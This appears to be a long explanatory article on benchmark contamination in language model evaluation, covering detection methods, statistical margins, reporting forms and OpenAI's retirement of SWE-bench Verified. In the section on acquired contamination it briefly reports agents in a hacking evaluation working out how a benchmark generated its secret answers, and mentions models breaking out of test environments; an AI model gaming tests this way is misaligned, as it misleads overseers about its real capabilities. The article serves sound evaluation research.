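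But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large difference. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. The study also compares benchmarks at one point in time, so it doesn't directly measure how fast each one saturated.

The result is almost no evidence about leakage, because the index depends only on the scores and the number of questions. Scores can bunch together because all the best models have mastered the task, which can happen even when the questions are secret, or because all the models trained on the questions. If only one model did, its lead could make the benchmark look less saturated. A private set may therefore saturate as quickly as a public one and still give scores that are less affected by leakage.

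### Reworded and renumbered questions

Altering old questions takes much less work than writing new ones. An evaluator can reword a question, reorder its options, or change its numbers and recalculate the answer. A model that only memorised the original wording should do worse on the altered version.

Testing a model on altered questions detects only some contamination. In Singh's LeakScale experiment, the gains from exposure remained after the questions were paraphrased, and Xiao and Cheng's models that had trained on paraphrases passed a test based on those same paraphrases. Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer useless, but a model can still apply a memorised method. It can also make a question harder, for instance if the new numbers no longer cancel neatly, or leave a GPQA question without a correct option.

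In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting can hide the usual signs of exposure. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months, then compared eight models' accuracy on questions from papers published before and after each model's cutoff. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher on average after the cutoff, although it should have been lower if the models had benefited from seeing the older papers.

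When the researchers instead blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and had models fill them in, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff. In one set of papers, Llama 3.1 405B dropped from 48.1% to 42.9%. In another set, three models dropped by only 0.7 to 2.3 points. Filling in a blank also depends more on recall than solving a multi-step problem does, so the rewriting may not fully explain why the results differed. But Zhang, Dev and colleagues also had a language model transform LiveCodeBench problems without changing the underlying solutions, and the drop after the cutoff disappeared there too. Equal accuracy on rewritten questions from before and after a model's cutoff therefore doesn't show that the older source material was missing from its training data.

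### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 old questions and 76% of 500 new ones correctly. The gap is 4 points, but both scores depend on which questions happened to be in the sets. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ questions, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here that is 1.96 × √(0.16/500 + 0.1824/500), or about 5 points. The interval runs from about −1 to 9, so the true gap could be zero or more than twice the measured one. With the same percentages and different numbers of questions, the margins are:

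| Questions in each set | Margin | Interval for a gap of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 points | −17 to 25 |
| 198 | 8 points | −4 to 12 |
| 500 | 5 points | −1 to 9 |
| 3,300 | 2 points | 2 to 6 |

A single AIME competition has 30 problems, so it can reveal only very large gaps. Writing more new questions helps GPQA Diamond only up to a point, because its original 198 questions still contribute a margin of error of 5.6 points.

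Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on ArXivMath fell by 18.5 points from September to October, while the scores of the other models in the table above fell by 1 and 7 points. The model may have seen the September questions, but the drop could also be chance, because each edition had only about 50 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points. The October papers may also have covered subjects in which this model is weak.

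As with detector scores, repeated answers to the same question don't count as additional questions. Balunovic and colleagues collect four answers per question and calculate their intervals as if all the answers were independent. For a model that scores 90% on 30 problems, the resulting margin of error is about 5 points. If the model gets each problem either always right or always wrong, the margin for its ability on other problems is about 11 points.

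Reworded questions give a smaller margin of error because the evaluator can compare each one with its original. Suppose a model answers 12 of the 198 Diamond questions correctly only in the original wording and 4 only in the new wording, and the wording makes no difference to the rest. The gap is again 4 points, but the margin is 3.9 points instead of 8 because questions with the same result in both versions add no noise.

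### Unequal difficulty

Even a precisely measured drop in score on new questions can have a cause other than contamination, most obviously that the new questions are harder. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model with a July 2024 cutoff solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025. The paper attributes most of this 22-point gap to difficulty. The model reached a final answer less often on the new problems, but whenever it did, the answer was correct.

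When its reasoning never properly finished, the same model still gave the right answer in 6.6% of cases on the old problems, but in none on the new ones. The paper cites this as a sign that the model had memorised some old answers. But only 19 new problems fell into this group, and at a rate of 6.6%, there would be a 27% chance of seeing no correct answers.

Human results can help correct for differences in difficulty between years. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with the scores that equally successful human participants got in each year. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known. Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen2.5 model could complete some AIME 2024 problems word for word, but hardly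 any from 2025, which also points to memorisation. However, all the models answered the same 30 problems per year. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, many models would show a gap, so finding one in many models is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems.

New questions written to match an old benchmark can still differ from it. In 2024, researchers published GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems constructed much like those in GSM8K, to compare models' scores on the two. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) points out that slight differences between the sets might explain part of the gaps in scores, and that GSM1k came without a statistical test.

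Scores can also drop on newer questions because the events are further from the model's training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested models on forecasting events such as elections, using only events whose outcomes became known after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised them. Four of five leading models still did better on the earlier half of the events than on the later half, which an auditor would normally read as contamination. The models did better because their training data was more informative about the world shortly after the cutoff than a year later. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores from before and after a cutoff can't separate this effect from memorisation, however many questions there are, so a model that does equally well on both may still have memorised the old answers.

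The problem is probably smaller for physics exam questions than for forecasts, but it can affect any subject where knowledge changes. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of recent medical cases, used a model's release date when its training cutoff was undisclosed. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases newer than the model than on the full set. Either contamination or outdated medical knowledge could explain the lower scores.

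One way around the problem is to look for a sudden drop in scores at a model's training cutoff, because its memory of published questions should end abruptly there, while its general knowledge should fade gradually. On LiveCodeBench, Zhang and Stadie compared two older models with models that had later cutoffs. GPT-4o dropped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a statistically significant drop at the other dates they tested.

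This requires a known cutoff, which many open-weight developers don't provide. The alternative is to compare the suspect model with a control that has not seen the old questions:

inflation = (suspect's old score − suspect's new score) − (control's old score − control's new score)

If the suspect model drops from 80% on the original questions to 76% on the changed ones, and a clean control drops from 70% to 67%, the estimated inflation is 1 point, not 4. The control doesn't have to be as good as the suspect model, but the change in questions has to affect both equally. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as a control, the estimated inflation rose because GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to benefit from recent knowledge.

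Very short correct answers to hard questions can also suggest recall. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that a version of Claude Sonnet answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in AIME 2026. These two examples can't show how much of a score came from recall.

### ConStat

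ConStat, the method that Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev propose, extends the comparison from one control to many. It tests whether a model does better on a benchmark than its score on a reference benchmark predicts, given how other models do on both. For GPQA, it works like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a reference benchmark. This can be a reworded GPQA, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different science benchmark.
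2. They score a group of reference models on GPQA and on the reference benchmark. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev used 20 models and added an imaginary one that guesses at random.
3. They sort the scores on each benchmark and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on. A smooth curve through these pairs, H, converts a reference score into an expected GPQA score.
4. They score the suspect model on both and calculate δ = GPQA score − H(reference score).
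5. They repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn reference models and questions, which gives an interval for δ and a p-value. The null hypothesis is that δ is zero or less.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve gives an expected score of 37% on the original for models at that level, but this one scores 72%, so δ, the difference, is 35 points. The reference benchmark can be easier or harder than the original because the curve accounts for differences in difficulty.

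What a positive result means depends on the reference benchmark. If a model scores lower on reworded questions than on the originals, it probably memorised the wording. If it handles those but scores lower on new questions of the same kind, it learned the particular items. If it scores lower only on a different benchmark for the same ability, the cause may be harmless. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its MathQA score. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev suspect this was because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required it to choose an answer immediately.

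To validate ConStat, its developers fine-tuned two small models on benchmark questions in many different ways and kept 61 of the resulting models. With new questions as the reference, ConStat flagged 98% of these models. Its estimates of score inflation also agreed closely with the actual gaps between scores on questions the models had trained on and scores on held-out questions (r² = 0.94). Because all 61 models had trained on benchmark questions, the 98% figure does not measure how often the test would flag a model that had not.

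If the reference models are contaminated too, ConStat underestimates the inflation. Suppose clean models that score 60% on the reference benchmark would score 62% on GPQA, but exposure has added 10 points to every reference model's GPQA score, so the curve predicts 72%. A suspect model that also scores 60% on the reference benchmark but 75% on GPQA then appears inflated by 3 points instead of 13, and a clean model that scores 62% on GPQA falls 10 points below the curve. The method measures inflation relative to the reference models, so its results can be used to compare models but not to determine how good any of them is.

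Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B, whose GSM8K score appeared to be inflated by about 8 points. This check works if only a few reference models are contaminated, but not if all have gained equally, because then none stands out. Reference models released before GPQA would avoid the problem, but they are probably so much weaker than the 2026 model that the curve would have to be extrapolated far beyond the scores it was fitted to.

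### Soft contamination

A model has never seen new questions, but its training data may still contain many questions of the same kind. In February 2026, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for soft contamination, an intermediate case in which the data contains equivalents of the test questions in different words.

1. They took all of the model's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data.
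2. A language model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They did the same for the benchmark questions.
3. For each question, they picked the 100 training texts with the most similar embeddings.
4. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each of these texts was equivalent to the question.

They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP and for 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. When they looked only at the closest text, the CodeForces figure fell to 28.4%, so a more thorough search would probably find more equivalents. They found none for MuSR, a benchmark that includes murder mysteries.

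Many of the equivalents are probably not leaks. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, gives the example of an MBPP task to flatten a nested list, or turn lists within a list into one simple list. Olmo's training data contained a different program for the same task, but many programmers have written such programs with no connection to MBPP. The revised version also added a second automatic check and human review of 190 items, and the CodeForces figure barely changed, to 75.9%.

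To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies of half of a benchmark's questions or equivalents they had generated. They then tested it on that half, on the held-out half, and on a related benchmark. All scores are percentages. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, the table shows one of several kinds of equivalent.

| Benchmark | Score before | Trained on | Half used in training | Held-out half | Related benchmark, before and after |
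|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | 66.0 | Equivalents | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Olmo improved by about 21 points on MuSR mysteries it had never seen, as much as on those it had trained on. This is probably because a program generates the logic behind every mystery in the same way, so a method that solves one tends to solve the others. The training answers also included step-by-step reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and Olmo could imitate that reasoning on any mystery. Olmo hardly improved on True Detective, another set of mysteries. Texts that resembled MuSR questions without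 being equivalent to them didn't help much.

This effect does not hold for every benchmark. Equivalents of ZebraLogic puzzles barely changed the score, and one heavily altered kind lowered it to 28%. The 7-point held-out gain on MBPP is uncertain because Olmo's scores on the two halves already differed by about 6 points before training.

These experiments used far more benchmark material than a normal training set would contain, so Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate a realistic amount. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to a question, about 40% were equivalent to it, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training texts. They then fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, including four equivalents for each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and compared them with models trained on clean data.

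In the February version, Olmo 3 scored 66.4% on the mysteries with equivalents in its training data and 54.4% on the held-out mysteries, while the clean model scored 50.0% on the benchmark. Qwen3 scored slightly below its clean counterpart on the held-out mysteries, and Spiesberger and colleagues called the evidence for a held-out gain mixed. The revised version reports larger, statistically significant held-out gains of 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

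The change between versions and the small number of mysteries are both reasons for caution. The amount of equivalent material is also realistic only for very common tasks like those in MBPP, and it was concentrated in a short fine-tuning run instead of spread over trillions of tokens. Equivalents of GPQA questions are probably much rarer, unless developers generate them, because the questions are specialised and hard to write.

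### Contamination or learning

People disagree about whether a gain on held-out questions should count as contamination. The model did not memorise those questions, and people also prepare for exams by solving similar problems. Dekoninck and colleagues did something like this openly at MathArena, and few people would call it cheating. The team generated almost 6,000 questions from older papers and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on answers to them. This raised the model's score on newer ArXivMath questions by 2.8 points.

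Spiesberger and colleagues respond that people read scores on reasoning benchmarks as evidence of a general ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They call the generalisation behind the MuSR gains "shallow" because the gains did not carry over even to another set of mysteries. They acknowledge the objection that developers may aim to cover every common task in training, and that the resulting models are useful in practice. But they argue that developers with this aim should say so, because covering many familiar tasks may not be the same as handling new ones.

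The MBPP result complicates their position. After training on equivalents of MBPP tasks, the model's score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, also rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that their varied examples forced the model to generalise. It seems fair to call that learning, even though the examples came from a test set.

ConStat's definition gives a different classification because it counts only inflation that doesn't carry over to the reference benchmark. The fine-tuned MuSR model would show no inflation if the reference were new MuSR mysteries, but about 20 points of inflation if it were True Detective. The right reference depends on what the score is for, because the higher score reliably indicates how well the model solves MuSR-style mysteries but not how well it reasons in general.

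A model trained on thousands of generated graduate-level multiple-choice questions might do equally well on GPQA and on new questions in the same format, in which case neither ConStat nor a post-release test would detect anything unusual. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model can reason about science more generally should also give it new problems in another form, such as finding the error in a derivation or explaining an unexpected measurement.

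## Reporting and using the score

After these checks, the evaluator has a GPQA Diamond score and several test results, but probably still doesn't know whether the model trained on the questions. Readers will copy the score into comparison tables without the test results, so the evaluator should state the main limits right beside the score.

### A form that accepts "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues published a form for this purpose in August 2026. The evaluator fills it in for one score, not for a model or a benchmark. It has four fields:

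- **Strata:** scores for subgroups of questions, such as physics and biology, with the number of questions and the margin of error for each.
- **Elicitation budget:** the testing software and its version, the limit on tokens or computing time, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them.
- **Contamination controls:** a status for each of five types of contamination.
- **Regeneration:** whether others can produce new questions by the same procedure.

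The five types differ in what reaches the model and in what can prevent it.

| Type | What the model gets | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, exact, reworded or translated | Keeping the questions private |
| Derivative | The document from which someone wrote the question | Questions that draw on several sources |
| Temporal | The later outcome of something the question asks the model to predict | Questions about outcomes still open at the cutoff |
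| Distributional | The typical pattern of such questions | Testing altered or freshly generated versions |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Blocking network access and reading the transcripts |

The precaution against each type doesn't prevent the type listed below it. Keeping a medical benchmark private, for example, doesn't help if its creators wrote the questions from published case reports that the model trained on. Soft contamination can count as direct, if the model trained on a reworded copy of a leaked question, or as distributional, if it trained on an equivalent problem from an unrelated source.

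Acquired contamination depends on the run, so a benchmark's creators can't rule it out in advance. In a hacking evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026, agents worked out within hours how the benchmark generated its secret answers, and could then produce the answer to any task.

For each type, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with a reason: nobody outside the developer could check (unverifiable), someone could have checked but didn't (not assessed), or someone knows and won't say (withheld). A blank field wouldn't let readers distinguish these cases. For an open-weight model with private training data, direct contamination will usually be unverifiable. Distributional contamination is rarely unverifiable, because evaluators can test for it by altering the questions, which requires no access to the training data.

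Angulo and colleagues tested whether people who had not helped design these categories could apply them. They gave two such coders 12 system cards (developers' descriptions of their models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluations. The coders checked whether each document reported the five types and the other three fields for its first capability score. Three of the 41 documents were dropped. Of the remaining 38, 39% fully reported strata, 13% the elicitation budget and 5% direct contamination, and none covered all five types. No system card mentioned direct contamination of the score the coders checked, although a card that covers dozens of benchmarks may discuss it elsewhere.

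The coders often disagreed. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder coded some documents a second time, kappa was 0.84, so carelessness probably explains little of the disagreement.

Kappa can also be low because almost every answer is the same. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of documents, nearly always that the information was absent, yet kappa was 0.00. It is unknown whether they would agree about documents that do contain the information. For strata and acquired contamination, agreement was poor even by a measure that allows for this imbalance in answers. More than half of the remaining disputes about acquired contamination were about whether it applied at all.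 Angulo and colleagues have since added a rule for deciding this but have not tested it.

An evaluator filling in the form should have an easier task than the coders, because evaluators know what they did. But two evaluators might still choose different statuses for the same facts. One of the form's worked examples marks acquired contamination as "controlled" because the network was off and someone read the transcripts. Under the new rule, it should be "unknown", because nobody monitored whether the model had broken out of the test environment. The details beside each status are therefore more useful than the status itself. Readers also can't detect a false entry from the form alone.

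### A sample report

Here is a report for the 2026 model, with invented results. The evaluator commissioned 200 new questions in the style of GPQA and used them as clean controls for the detector and as a new test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 79.8% on GPQA Diamond (158 of 198 questions), margin of error 5.6 points |
| Elicitation | Public test software, version 1.4; one attempt per question; up to 32,000 tokens; no tools |
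| Strata | Overall score only, because scores by subject would have wide margins |
| Dates | Questions public since 2023; weights released in May 2026; developer states no cutoffs |
| Data access | None; the developer mentions decontamination but names no benchmarks or method |
| Detector | Min-K%++ on the question text, chosen in advance, 5% false alarm rate; result negative |
| Controls | 200 unpublished questions; a copy of the model trained on exact copies of 100 of them, and the detector separated these from the other 100 with an AUC of 0.70 |
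| Detectable fraction | 34% of the benchmark (67 questions) at 80% power; between about a quarter and a half, given the uncertainty in the AUC |
| New questions | 76.0% (152 of 200), a drop of 3.8 points; 95% interval −4 to 12 |
| Direct contamination | Unknown (unverifiable) |
| Derivative contamination | Unknown (not assessed) |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable; the questions don't ask for predictions |
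| Distributional contamination | Not controlled; no test on altered questions |
| Acquired contamination | Not applicable; the model had no access to anything outside its weights |
| Regeneration | Fixed set of expert-written questions; no generator |
| Remaining doubt | Smaller exposure; reworded or translated copies; reinforcement learning; answers from a contaminated teacher; unequal difficulty of the new questions |

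If the model had trained on 34% of the questions and gained 10 points on each, its score would be about 3 points too high. If it had gained 30 points on each, its score would be about 10 points too high. The new-question result is compatible with either.

The same evaluator might have written only "We found no evidence of contamination." That sentence would be just as true if the detector had an AUC of 0.52, or if the evaluator had barely looked. It says nothing about how much contamination the test could have missed, and many readers will take it to mean that there was none. A better version is:

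*The developer has not published the training data, so we do not know whether the model trained on GPQA. A test for exact copies was negative. It could easily have missed exposure to fewer than a third of the questions, and we did not test for reworded or translated copies.*

In a table with room for only a few words, "79.8 ± 5.6, contamination unknown" would do.

### What people use the score for

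How much the remaining doubt matters depends on the decision the score will inform. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to see which of several models is best, and using it as a certificate that a model is ready for some purpose. Comparing models requires only that their scores be in the right order, while certifying a model also requires that the score itself be accurate and that the test measure the ability in question.

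**Ranking models.** When models take the same test, contamination cancels out only if it raised all their scores equally, and it may not have. One base model from 2026 recited a third of GPQA's main set, and another recited none of it. Even models with identical exposure can gain different amounts. Angulo and colleagues cite a controlled study of machine translation in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much in models with 8 billion parameters as in models with 1 billion.

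Suppose two models trained on the same half of a benchmark's questions. Without that exposure, the larger model would have scored 60% and the smaller one 62%. If exposure raised the larger model's accuracy on those questions by 10 percentage points and the smaller model's by 4, they would score 65% and 64%, and the larger model would wrongly rank first. Exposure can also favour the weaker model, which has more wrong answers to correct. An evaluator usually doesn't know which effect is larger.

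**Tracking progress.** An old benchmark's questions have had more time to enter the training data of newer models, whose developers have also had more time to prepare for its format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With equal computing power for pretraining, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. After this fine-tuning, the newer models led by half a point on each benchmark.

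One objection is that so much practice may have given the older models real abilities that the newer ones already had. A further experiment makes this less likely for MMLU, but the objection is harder to dismiss for GSM8K. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear lead in the usual format, where the model never sees the options side by side. A lead appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice. The newer models were apparently better at multiple-choice tests, and GPQA is also multiple choice.

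When a score is used to claim a capability, any inflation counts in full, because there is no second model whose inflation could offset it. Subtracting 10 points of inflation would still leave the model in the sample report at about 70%, against 65% for specialists. It is therefore reasonable to claim that the model matches specialists on these questions, though the margin of error means this is not certain. A score of 72% would not support the claim, because the same subtraction would leave 62%. Neither score would show that the model can do a specialist's job.

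**Ruling out a dangerous capability.** Suppose a developer will release a model only if it scores below 50% on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Contamination raises the score and makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a low score is still reassuring in this respect, even if the model may have trained on the questions. It would be a mistake to dismiss a high score as contamination when nobody has measured the inflation. But a low score can also result from too few attempts or too small a token limit, which is one reason to report the elicitation budget.

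The direction reverses when a high score is reassuring, as in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model that has memorised the test requests may refuse those and comply with new ones. Koyejo points out that the consequences of errors differ too. A research team misled by a benchmark mostly wastes its own time, whereas a wrong release decision may harm people who had no part in the testing.

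### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project, and tests from that project grade the model's fix. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they announced new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores, and it advised other developers to stop too.

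One reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on each task. It gave GPT-5 the task and the reference fix, and allowed it up to 15 turns to elicit details that the other model should not have been able to provide. One judge model rated the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the changed code with the right line numbers. This is verbatim extraction, but OpenAI gives only examples, so the fraction of tasks exposed remains unknown.

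The other reason, faulty tasks, would have existed without any contamination. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the task had not requested. Since OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, this is not the rate for the whole benchmark, which has 500 tasks. But if none of the 82 were solvable without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

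The two problems made each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also supply details the task doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added it around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

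Faulty tests also matter for safety decisions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a model look less capable than it is, so a safety assessment that uses the score could underestimate the model's risk.

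OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety made the same switch on its progress dashboard, as described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the new benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. It withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of the faults had the opposite effect from those in the earlier benchmark, raising scores because tests that checked too little let incomplete fixes pass.

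### Audit trails

Ganhotra's November article, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), draws a general rule from these two cases: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The audit trail would accompany the score and describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what was done to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would give a separate score for that part.

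OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because the company published its findings without saying which tasks were faulty. Ganhotra also notes that developers add footnotes about memorisation to their coding scores but report the scores anyway. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, whose results outsiders can't check at all.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 59% on GPQA's main set and 50% on the questions that it did not recite. The second score would be easy to report alongside the first. It isn't a corrected score, but readers who saw both would know that there was a problem.

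Publishing every task for inspection also makes it easier for the tasks to end up in training data. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) releases 24 of the 100 tasks in a new coding benchmark and withholds the rest. Others can inspect the 24 for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found, but they have to trust Pigott on the other 76.

### Whether rankings survive

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, thinks their main product has always been rankings rather than scores. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another when scores do not. His main evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers built a dataset of noisy web data that resembled the standard dataset, ImageNet, only in size. When they retrained the important models on it,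 the models ranked in the same order. Koyejo cites a similar result from a new ImageNet test set, on which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order barely changed.

Some support for this comes from coding benchmarks. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found that 25 of the 98 graded tasks in SWE-Milestone had tests that depended on names or file paths a model could not have inferred. Removing those tests changed scores but left the ranking largely intact.

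The image models, however, had all trained on the same data. Language models have not, and Hardt accepts that this now threatens rankings as well, because a worse model may simply have prepared better for the test. His remedy is to give every model the same preparation, as in the comparison of older and newer models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the order. Without the extra training, two benchmarks put an average pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. With it, they agreed about 88% of the time. (These percentages are conversions of a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.52 and 0.76, ignoring ties.)

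LM-Harmony is a public leaderboard that works this way. This approach may also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from ICML 2026, models developers as players in a game who decide how much to train for a benchmark. Under current practice, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever the developers choose, at least one of them could do better by changing its own choice. If the leaderboard tunes every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks the models by their underlying quality.

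The method has limits for evaluating the 2026 model. The 61 models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most evaluators cannot fine-tune one with more than a trillion. A buyer can also use the resulting ranking only to see which model would be best after further training, which may not be the best one to use as it is. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and GPQA has none, though multiple-choice questions from elsewhere might work. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning at test time and needs no training set. It made the rankings on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA more similar.

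Giving every model the same preparation also corrects mainly for familiarity with a type of question. If one model has memorised GPQA answers, practising on other science questions won't teach other models those answers, so the first model may keep its advantage. A leaderboard that uses this method would still have to report what is known about each model's exposure to the benchmark.
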